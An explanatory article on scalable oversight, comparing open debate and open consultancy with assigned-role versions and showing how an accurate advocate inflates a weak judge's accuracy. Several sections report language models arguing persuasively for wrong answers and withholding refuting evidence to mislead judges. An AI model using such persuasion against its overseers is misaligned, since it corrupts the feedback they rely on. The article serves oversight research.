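# Ceiling effects in open debate and open consultancy when strong advocates choose their own side

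## What are open debate and open consultancy?

Open debate and open consultancy are procedures in which a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, checks the answers of a strong AI model. In both, the strong model chooses which answer to defend. It argues unopposed in open consultancy, while in open debate a second model has to argue for the other answer. The judge reads the arguments and decides which answer to accept.

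Open debate and open consultancy are methods of scalable oversight, which is AI safety research on how people can keep giving accurate feedback to systems that know more than they do. Developers shape language models in large part through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, training rewards both. Researchers in scalable oversight try to get AI systems to help with the rating, by arguing, criticising or answering questions, without anyone having to trust those systems. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A strong language model stood in for the system beyond human ability, and weaker models stood in for the human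 judges. The questions had known answers, so the experimenters could mark every judge's decision.

### One problem, judged several ways

One of their nine tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. For each problem, a model wrote 32 short programs. The experimenters ran them, kept one that produced the right number and one that produced a wrong number, and asked the judge to choose between the two.

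A simpler problem has the same structure. A baker makes 48 rolls, sells a quarter of them in the morning and half of the remainder in the afternoon. How many are left? The candidate answers are 18 and 12. The correct answer is 18, since 36 rolls remain after the morning and half of 36 is 18. Someone who answers 12 has calculated the afternoon's sales as half of the original 48.

In direct question answering, a model sees the question and the two answers and picks one without seeing any arguments. The judge's score on this task is the baseline that an oversight protocol should beat, because otherwise the strong model's arguments have not helped the judge. When the strong model does the task, its pick shows which answer it prefers.

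Consultancy adds one advocate, an expert called the consultant, who argues for one answer. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The experimenter chooses which answer the consultant defends, with a 50% chance of each, so half the time the consultant has to defend 12. The consultant can argue that a quarter plus a half makes three quarters, which leaves a quarter of the 48 rolls, or 12. A good judge asks "half of what?", but a weaker one may not think to.

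Debate adds a second advocate. One defends 18 and the other defends 12, so the judge can now read "half of what remained, not half of everything" next to the argument about three quarters. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the debaters had three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn, and could think in private before writing what the judge would see. The hope for debate goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), whose central claim in *AI safety via debate* is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical hypothesis that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

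In both consultancy and debate, as just described, the experimenter assigns each expert an answer to defend. The early experiments with language models, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used these assigned roles. Michael and colleagues had two reasons for the coin toss in consultancy. They wanted a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the expert is openly adversarial whenever it defends the wrong answer. They also wanted the judge to start from even odds, as in debate, so that the two scores would be comparable. They noted that a real RLHF model may well be right more than half the time.

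### Letting the advocate choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum in March of that year, proposed dropping the coin toss. His procedure is a way of training a strong expert whom nobody trusts:

1. Ask the expert to pick a side of a two-sided question.
2. Ask it to justify that side.
3. Show the side and the justification to a non-expert, ask how likely it is that the side is correct, and use that probability as the expert's reward.

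Ordinary consultancy, as Roger describes it, differs from open consultancy only in the first step, where the side is assigned at random. He thought open consultancy was a stronger baseline and wanted researchers to use it instead. He reasoned that an expert rewarded for being convincing will choose the true side whenever it is easier to argue for.

Kenton and colleagues adopted open consultancy in July 2024 and introduced open debate alongside it. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, is assigned the answer that the same model would give if asked the question directly, and the other, the antagonist, is assigned the remaining answer. A strong model will nearly always choose 18 on the baker's problem. The judge then hears only a case for 18 in open consultancy, but in open debate it hears the protagonist argue for 18 and the antagonist argue for 12. The open consultant argues for 12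 only in the rare case where the strong model makes the mistake itself.

"Choose" slightly overstates what the advocates did, because the researchers generated no new conversations for the open protocols. They reused the assigned-role transcripts. For consultancy, they kept only those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own answer under direct question answering. For debate, they kept the transcripts and marked the matching debater as the protagonist, so an open debate is word for word an assigned debate, plus a record of which side the model would have taken. The judge therefore worked from the instructions of the assigned-role game, in which the consultant argues for "the correct or incorrect answer", and had no indication that the advocate was now on the side it believed.

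People who use AI systems usually have that hint, because a deployed model gives the answer it prefers rather than being randomly assigned to argue for a false one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the overseer at deployment is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with human judges who saw a model's own answer and knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which gave them a reason to accept the answer before reading the model's argument.

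Roger observes that RLHF is already close to open consultancy, since the model chooses what to say and is rewarded for output that the reward model (a stand-in trained on human ratings) rates as convincing. He says it differs in that reward models score outputs on more than convincingness and may have memorised the true answers to training questions, though memorisation doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer yet.

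Julian Michael replied under the same post that the idea was not specific to consultancy. If developers trained a model by debate, the reward for winning would feed back into the part of the model that decides the answer, so the model would also pick its own side. He therefore thought open consultancy should be compared with "open" debate, and said he had never meant the 50/50 version as a way to answer questions in practice. That seems right, and it suggests that assigned roles are an experimental tool for isolating the effect of the arguments, while the open protocols are closer to what anyone would deploy.

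### What the second model may do

"Open debate" can mean several arrangements, and a score from one of them does not carry over to another.

In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the antagonist can't choose its side. If the candidate answers are 18, which is right, and 12, the antagonist must make the best case it can for 12 when the protagonist picks 18, and for 18 when the protagonist mistakenly picks 12. This guarantees that one of them always argues for the right answer. The drawback is that when the protagonist is right, as a strong model is on most questions, the judge has to listen to an equally capable model defending a falsehood.

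Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replace the antagonist with a critic. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem instead of picking from a pair. The critic reads the solution and agrees or disagrees before any speeches begin, and neither side can change position afterwards. The two can both win or both lose. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. A competent critic agrees with the baker's 18. It disagrees with 12 if it notices the slip, but it may miss it. Elasky and colleagues describe this critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate. They also prefer to compare debate with open rather than assigned consultancy, because the open consultant lacks a critic but isn't handicapped by having to defend something it thinks is false.

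In a third arrangement, both advocates choose freely and may choose the same answer. This is the oldest of the three. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the two agents first state their answers, "which may be the same", and then take turns making statements until the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Assigned sides came later, with the experiments. Kenton and colleagues did not test the free version, but they suggested that it was worth exploring and might improve judge accuracy further. However, free choice does not guarantee that the advocates will disagree. Two copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, and when both answer 12, the judge never hears a case for 18.

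Michael's sketch of debate in training is close to the forced version. The model argues for the answer it expects to be most convincing, against the answer it thinks is next most likely to win.

### Whose answer counts

The answer recorded at the end of a session can be either the judge's or the advocate's, and this further ambiguity has caused confusion between researchers.

Kenton and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as the final answer. If the judge is not persuaded by the case for 18, the final answer is 12. Roger instead uses the advocate's choice. After training, the user asks the advocate to pick a side, and that side is the final answer. The judge is involved only during training, when it assigns rewards. Irving and colleagues had the same idea for debate. They write that, after training, one can stop as soon as the agents have stated their answers, because the purpose of the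 debate was to train them.

Roger raised the difference himself in the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. He wrote that he thinks of open consultancy as "a way of extracting the beliefs of a model", not as a way of catching its mistakes. On that view, it is neither surprising nor a serious objection that a judge goes along with a consultant who sincerely believes something false. He wanted to know whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it believes. Kenton and colleagues replied that the judge's verdict is the feedback the consultant would receive in training, so anyone who cares about the quality of that feedback should measure the verdict.

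Both positions are coherent, but they serve different aims. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two aims of scalable oversight, which are to train a model so that honesty is its best policy and to catch a model when it says something false. Taking the advocate's choice as the answer makes sense only for the first aim, and only after training. But open-role experiments so far have mostly used advocates that were not trained to persuade a judge. Recchia and colleagues note that Roger considers this training important if open consultancy is to be a strong baseline. Their own study follows Kenton and colleagues in using the term more broadly, for a consultant who merely picks a side and justifies it.

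### Three rates

Three numbers describe an open protocol when its answer is the judge's verdict. Advocate accuracy, p, is the share of questions on which the advocate (the protagonist, in open debate) chooses the correct answer. The acceptance rate, r, is the share of those questions on which the judge accepts the advocate's answer. The catch rate, w, is the share of the remaining questions, where the advocate is wrong, on which the judge rejects its answer.

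Suppose a strong model works through 200 problems like the baker's and picks the right answer on 190 of them. Then p is 0.95. If the judge accepts 171 of those 190 answers, r is 0.9. On the other ten problems, the model argued for a wrong answer, such as 12 rolls. If the judge rejected that answer on three of the ten, w is 0.3. Only these ten problems test whether the judge can catch an error. With assigned consultants, the experimenter fixes p at one half, so 100 of the 200 problems would test this.

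The usual headline figure, the share of all questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer, is an average of r and w weighted by p. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show how misleading this average can be by describing a deliberately bad protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the strong model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. In a quick trial on a sample of GSM8K, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose the correct side more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would also have scored above 90%. That judge's acceptance rate would have been perfect and its catch rate zero. They argue that OpenTrust would outscore any real protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, even though it provides no oversight.

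Although nobody seriously proposes OpenTrust, a judge in open consultancy may drift towards it after learning that the advocate is usually right. The judge's accuracy will still look excellent. A high score in open debate or open consultancy could therefore mean that the judge can catch errors, or only that there were few to catch.

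## How can a judge score well without catching any errors?

With only two candidate answers, a judge that rejects the wrong one has chosen the right one. In the 200-problem example above, the judge therefore reached the correct answer 174 times (171 acceptances and three rejections), an accuracy of 87%. If it had ignored the arguments and accepted every answer, it would have scored 95%.

The same sum works for any advocate and any judge. A judge can reach the correct answer in two ways. It can accept the answer of an advocate who is right, which happens on a share p·r of all questions, because the advocate is right on p of them and the judge accepts r of those. Or it can reject the answer of an advocate who is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − p)·w. Adding the two gives the formula:

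judge accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·w

A judge earns the first term by agreeing with the advocate and the second by catching errors. The catch rate is weighted by the advocate's error rate, 1 − p, so catching errors affects the score less as the advocate gets better.

Doctors use the same formula for diagnostic tests. If a wrong answer is treated as the disease, then w is the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects), r is its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and 1 − p is the prevalence. According to *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many sick and healthy people the investigators included. Accuracy measured in one population therefore may not hold in another with a different prevalence, and a judge's accuracy on one set of questions may not hold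 for an easier set or a better advocate.

### The score for agreeing with everything

A judge who always defers to the advocate, as in OpenTrust, has r = 1 and w = 0, so the formula gives a score of p. Catching errors can raise that score by at most 1 − p.

If an advocate is right on 980 of 1,000 problems, a judge who always defers to it scores 98% without catching any errors. A second judge, who accepts every right answer and catches half of the 20 wrong ones, scores 99%. On a harder set of 1,000 problems, where the advocate is right on only 600, the first judge scores 60%, while the second still catches half of the errors and scores 80%. The difference in skill is the same on both sets, but the gap between the judges' scores is one point on the easy set and 20 points on the hard set.

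If both judges accept right answers equally often, the gap between their scores is (1 − p) times the difference in their catch rates. If each judge sees its own random sample of 1,000 problems and p is 0.98, chance will typically shift the difference between their scores by about half a point, so a real gap of one point is hard to tell from luck. When p is 0.60, chance shifts the difference by about two points, but the real gap is 20 points.

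Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into this ceiling in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested whether people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, could do better together than either did alone. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions, the model answered 98.3% of the 180 test questions correctly and got three wrong. They dropped the set from their experiments on combining human and AI answers because it left too little room for improvement, and added a different set of search questions on which the model scored 86.7%. That was surely the right decision, because three errors are too few to estimate a catch rate.

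How often the judge agrees with the advocate also limits the judge's possible scores. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser converges on the adviser's own accuracy as the person follows it more often. In the paper's example, the adviser is right two thirds of the time and the person follows it two thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they reject only bad advice and 33.3% if they reject only good advice. The range is much narrower for the advocate with 98% accuracy. A judge who accepts 980 of its 1,000 answers scores 100% if all 20 rejections are correct and 96% if all 20 are mistaken.

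### When suspicion costs points

The judge that caught half the errors also accepted every right answer, which real judges seldom manage. A more suspicious judge might catch 80% of wrong answers but also reject 5% of right ones. With the 98% advocate, it would catch 16 of the 20 errors and reject 49 right answers, for a score of 94.7%. A judge that always deferred would score 98% without catching any errors. Even if the suspicious judge caught all 20, it would score only 95.1%, because it would still reject one right answer in 20.

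| Judge | r | w | Accuracy at p = 0.98 | Accuracy at p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 98.0% | 60.0% |
| Accepts all right answers, catches half the errors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Suspicious | 0.95 | 0.80 | 94.7% | 89.0% |

A judge beats deference only if it catches more wrong answers than it rejects right ones, that is, if (1 − p)·w is greater than p·(1 − r). In other words, the ratio of w to 1 − r has to exceed the ratio of p to 1 − p. That second ratio is 1.5 when p is 0.60 and 49 when p is 0.98. The suspicious judge rejects wrong answers 16 times as readily as right ones, which is plenty for the hard set and not nearly enough for the easy one. (What such reversals do to a ranking of protocols is a matter for later.)

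Deferring is therefore reasonable for a judge who wants to be right as often as possible. If the judge knows that the advocate is right 98% of the time, it should reject an answer only on evidence that is at least 49 times as likely when the advocate is wrong as when the advocate is right. A weak judge will rarely have such evidence. Paying judges for accuracy gives them the same reason to defer. But a judge who always defers gives verdicts that are useless as training feedback.

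Researchers who study how people use AI advice draw a similar distinction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the person's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones separately, with its own losses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that users who follow every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it.

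### What people did with a consultant who was usually right

Recchia and colleagues give the most direct evidence so far on whether real judges behave like this in open consultancy. They started from an encouraging result in *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

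Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a collection of questions that test factual knowledge, participants who ended up right had taken fewer turns in the conversation than those who ended up wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Those who took no turns did best. This fits a simple strategy of answering for yourself when you know the answer and deferring to the model when you don't. Someone who does this can outscore the model without ever finding a flaw in its argument, because they correct its wrong answers using what they already knew. The advantage would shrink as models come to know more. The evidence is only a correlation, since harder questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. However, the pattern was absent on a reading task about long stories, where the strategy could not have worked because participants had no time to read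 the stories in full.

For their own two experiments, they chose topics most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 participants recruited online answered four questions each. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final estimate. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. The instructions included the interrogation tips that Bowman and colleagues had thought useful, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer.

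Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Accepting all the model's original answers would have given them 75%, and the shortfall was statistically significant. When the model's original answer was wrong, participants still ended up right in 72 of 192 cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers. They were much closer to the suspicious judge than to the deferring one, and their score suffered because they rejected roughly 100 right answers while correcting only 72 errors.

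Even 37.5% overstates how many participants caught the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of those conversations. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and argued for the right answer, so the participant may only have been agreeing with it. Four people seem to have given the opposite answer to the one they intended, one broke the rules by asking an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 people, about 21% of the 192, who drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent model would presumably have misled many of those 40 as well.

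Participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. Overall, they scored 73% and the other group 69%, and the planned test found no significant benefit. Such a benefit is hard to see in the overall score because only a quarter of the questions tested error-catching. By the formula, even a 16-point rise in the catch rate would add just four points to the overall score.

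The second experiment, which Recchia and colleagues treat as the main one in the peer-reviewed version, gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants made an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

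The two groups scored 73% and 74%, again no better than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer. People became more confident in that answer after reading it, and more confident still after their own research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong, so the research had some value. But many seem to have treated finding no contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

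The spread of the scores also suggests that GPT-4's answers pulled both good and bad researchers towards its own accuracy. A participant who deferred to GPT-4 on every question would have got exactly 36 right, and the scores in the control group had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, or about two questions. A separate group of ten people, who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the experimenters did not assign them at random.

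Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible but not established. Everyone in the randomised groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing it from the difficulty of the questions. A layperson who reads about surgery for 20 minutes may well find misleading support for the wrong answer, whether or not GPT-4 suggested it.

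Their practical conclusions do not depend on the diagnosis. They want researchers to test whether a protocol beats simple deference, and to consider open consultancy as a baseline. They also warn of "implicit consultancy", in which judges who know the model's answer, or think they can guess it, may lean towards it before any debate begins. They say their null results apply only to the two simple aids they tried, and are little evidence about expert judges or stronger protocols such as multi-turn debate. Both experiments also used models from 2023 and fixed p at 0.75. With a more accurate advocate, judges would have more reason to defer.

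### Later experiments with other kinds of advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both rates directly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the technical details, a written explanation, or both. The table compares the versions with the least and most information with the first experiment of Recchia and colleagues.

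| Judges (p = 0.75 throughout) | r | w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who always defers | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| People questioning GPT-3.5 | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Used cars, overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Used cars, separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

On the car listings, accuracy rose by five points from the barest to the fullest version of the display, while the catch rate fell by eight. People had come to accept the advice more readily, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the extra information had made them better judges. The fall in the catch rate across the four versions was within the range of chance, but when Mishra and colleagues pooled the data to isolate the effect of the separate verdicts, they found a significant drop, from 41.9% to 35.8%. At the least, there is no sign that anyone got better at spotting bad advice.

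The same people overrode the model on 30.5% of listings, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice with a wrong decision. All four groups would have scored higher by always following the model's advice.

Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on harder material. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to 122 questions on which the model was least confident. When the model's own answer was right, this raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Overall they scored 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. The advice was mostly wrong, so a good reputation on these questions cannot explain why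 people relied on it.

People can defer to a bad adviser too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which mere access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to say that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When the experimenters rewarded accuracy, participants sought the advice less and answered more accurately. Such a reward should reduce reliance on a poor adviser, but it would favour agreeing with one who is right 98% of the time.

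*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Teams in a question-answering contest failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice in only 1.7% of the cases where they had one. These teams were slightly too stubborn. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

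## Does assigning half the advocates to the wrong answer avoid the problem?

Assigning roles removes the reward for always deferring to the consultant. When the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, p is 0.5 and the judge's accuracy is the average of r and w. A judge who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 50%, which leaves the range from 50% to 100% to show differences in judgement. A judge who accepts every right answer and catches half the errors scores 75%. The suspicious judge, which did worse than blind agreement when the advocate was right 98% of the time, now scores 87.5%, compared with 50% for blind agreement.

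### What the first experiments found

Michael and colleagues used reading questions about science fiction stories. The experts could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Nineteen people took part as experts and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In other sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters, so judges had about the same amount to read in either format.

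In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues kept the task but used only language models as experts. They ran a consultancy for each of the two answers and averaged the judges' accuracy, so exactly half the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

| Experts and judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% |
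| GPT-4 experts, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, language-model judges (2024) | 76% | 54% |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Kenton and colleagues later found that debate outperformed assigned consultancy on all nine of their tasks. The only result in the table that favours consultancy is the 2023 GPT-4 result, and that gap was small and well within the range of chance.

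Judges who score 54% with assigned consultants can barely tell a right consultant from a wrong one, but the same judges might look excellent in open consultancy. For example, if they accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 18% of wrong ones, they would average 54% with assigned consultants and 88.6% with an advocate who chose a side and was right 98% of the time.

Assigning half the advocates to the wrong answer does not stop judges from deferring to them, but a judge who always defers will be wrong about half the time. Khan and colleagues read the consultancies that their human judges had got wrong. In 14% of these, the judge had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence for the wrong answer. Far more often (74%), the judge had tried and failed to get the decisive quotation from the consultant.

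### Why Michael wanted even odds

Julian Michael defended this design in 2024, in his reply to Roger's post *Open consultancy*. He used an example to argue that the final accuracies of debate and consultancy would not otherwise be comparable. Suppose researchers compare debate with an RLHF model that they are fairly sure is right 90% of the time. They could score 90% by accepting the model's answer to every question, without supervising it at all. A debate judge can't do this, because the judge starts with no reason to favour either of the two advocates. The human debates of 2023 reached 84% accuracy, so they would have scored lower than simply accepting the model's answers.

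Researchers could try to correct for the different starting points, but Michael thought this would make the results harder to interpret. It might also make it harder, Michael thought, for human judges to stay calibrated, or as confident as their accuracy warrants.

He also argued that the information gained from supervision is easier to see when the judge starts with little, and the arithmetic supports this. A judge at even odds is missing one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a fair coin toss. If the judge knows that the advocate is right 90% of the time, only 0.47 bits are missing, and at 98% only 0.14. Even a perfect protocol can't add more than the missing amount, so good and mediocre protocols differ little in how much they add.

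Michael and colleagues had scored their judges in a similar way. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in the human debates but −1.24 in the human consultancies. Consultancy judges picked the right answer 74% of the time and still averaged below −1, because the extra rounds lost them points and they were often overconfident. The natural baseline is −1 only because the odds are even. If the advocate were known to be right 98% of the time, a judge could average −0.14 just by giving the advocate's answer a probability of 98% every time.

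There was also a practical reason. Nobody had yet got debate training to work, so no debate-trained model could attach probabilities to its own answers. Michael considered such a model the fair comparison for a 90%-accurate RLHF model, and hoped it would do better. In the meantime, he gave both protocols a prior of 50/50.

He expected the ceiling to return once models chose their own answers in training, because judges might stop paying attention to a model that had become reasonably trustworthy. He suggested that focusing supervision on the error cases might be enough to fix this, since it would bring the prior back towards 50/50. For example, if a cheap check flagged 30 of an advocate's 1,000 answers and 15 of them were wrong, the judge would face even odds on those 30. If the advocate had made 20 errors in all, nobody would review the other five. Errors are easy to find in an experiment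 with known answers, but a developer who doesn't know the answers has to guess where the errors are, and would have less need of a judge if those guesses were very accurate.

### A test on people with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) still used the 50/50 design to test whether debate helps people who already have firm views. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant with a randomly assigned side. Each session had three rounds, in which the participant could ask questions, and participants gave a verdict before and after. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

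Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a 4–10% lead for debate across COVID-19 and climate claims.

The small change under consultancy hides two large ones. Rahman and colleagues split the consultancies by whether the consultant was right and whether the participant had agreed with it at the start:

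| Consultant's side | Participant at the start | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right | Disagreed | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

With the rows pooled, right consultants raised accuracy from 62% to 84% and wrong ones lowered it from 61% to 37%, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The acceptance rate was therefore about 84% and the catch rate about 37%. Of the 140 participants who began with the right answer and then met a wrong consultant, 71 gave it up.

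The even split between right and wrong consultants also helps explain why debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 points among the sceptics, a lead that could have been chance. The two groups accepted right consultants about equally often (86% and 82%), but people with mainstream beliefs rejected only 29% of wrong consultants, while the sceptics rejected 47%. If consultants had been right 98% of the time and these rates had stayed the same, the mainstream group would have scored 85% and the sceptics 81%, so the group that was easier to mislead would have looked like the better judges. This explanation is tentative because the difference in overall consultancy accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant when Rahman and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics.

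### What a forced answer leaves out

Assigning sides by coin toss determines which questions the advocate gets wrong, as well as how many. An assigned error is as likely on an easy question, like the baker's, as on a hard one, whereas a model's own errors cluster on questions it finds difficult.

An assigned wrong answer may also differ from the mistake the model would have made on its own. Michael and colleagues used the wrong option that human readers had most often marked as the best distractor, and Kenton and colleagues generally drew a wrong option at random from a multiple-choice list. A weaker model acting as judge may well share some of the stronger model's misconceptions, and it would then be least likely to catch the mistakes the stronger model makes on its own.

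Random assignment gives an experiment equal power to study right and wrong advocates, but Recchia and colleagues add that it cannot show the bias that may arise when judges know the answer the model really gives.

A model may argue poorly for an answer it would not have given. In the 2023 experiment, judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but accepted only 74% of its right answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges notice when a consultant lies badly but remain somewhat suspicious of an honest one. They add that GPT-4 may be a weak liar partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues found that their models would often concede when told to argue for a wrong answer, which they call a "self-defeating bias". When an advocate concedes, the judge's correct verdict is little evidence of the judge's skill. Khan and colleagues reduced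 the bias by rewriting the prompts and choosing tempting wrong answers.

The human consultants of 2023 were much better at deceiving their judges and succeeded 40% of the time. Judges therefore caught them 60% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4 on the same kind of question. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added GPT-4 late in the data collection and the participants changed over the months. Still, the catch rate seems to measure the consultant's skill at lying as well as the judge's skill at noticing.

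Models appear to argue poorly for wrong answers partly because too little effort goes into selecting their arguments. Khan and colleagues had each consultant write several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Consultants assigned the wrong answer gained more from this than those assigned the right one, and the judges' accuracy fell. Their explanation is that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones. By 2025, GPT-4o could argue effectively for wrong answers, at least on COVID-19, where people accepted them in 63% of sessions.

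The bias may also run the other way. An assigned consultant can know the truth and hide it, and 52% of the mistaken verdicts in the human consultancies involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer has no reason to hide the passage that refutes it, and might quote it when asked. A forced falsehood could therefore be easier or harder to catch than an honest mistake. (Kenton and colleagues' open-role results allow a comparison of the two.)

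### Is consultancy a fair opponent for debate?

Every debate includes a case for the right answer, but half of all assigned consultancies do not. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that debate's win over assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They think this is worth knowing but of little use for finding the best protocol. Kenton and colleagues concede that the 50/50 assignment in their own study probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

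A judge who answers alone is in one respect a harder baseline to beat than consultancy, because nobody is trying to mislead that judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly beat this baseline on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate had a small advantage or none. Much of debate's lead over consultancy on those tasks may therefore come from how badly consultancy did.

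Assigning the consultant's side by coin flip may make consultancy look too weak, but letting an accurate consultant choose can make it look too strong. In the COVID-19 study, if participants had kept the same acceptance and catch rates, consultancy would have matched debate's 70% accuracy once the consultant was right on about 70% of the claims, and exceeded it if the consultant was right more often. That advantage would have been a ceiling effect, because participants would have had fewer errors to catch but would not have judged any better.

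One way to avoid this problem is to give the judge both sides without a debate. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues that introduced this method, called "double consultancy", and found it the strongest of the baselines tried. Recchia and colleagues used a similar procedure, showing people an argument for each answer. If debate beats double consultancy, the improvement is more likely to come from the exchange between the debaters than from the mere presence of a second argument.

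### A measurement, not an imitation

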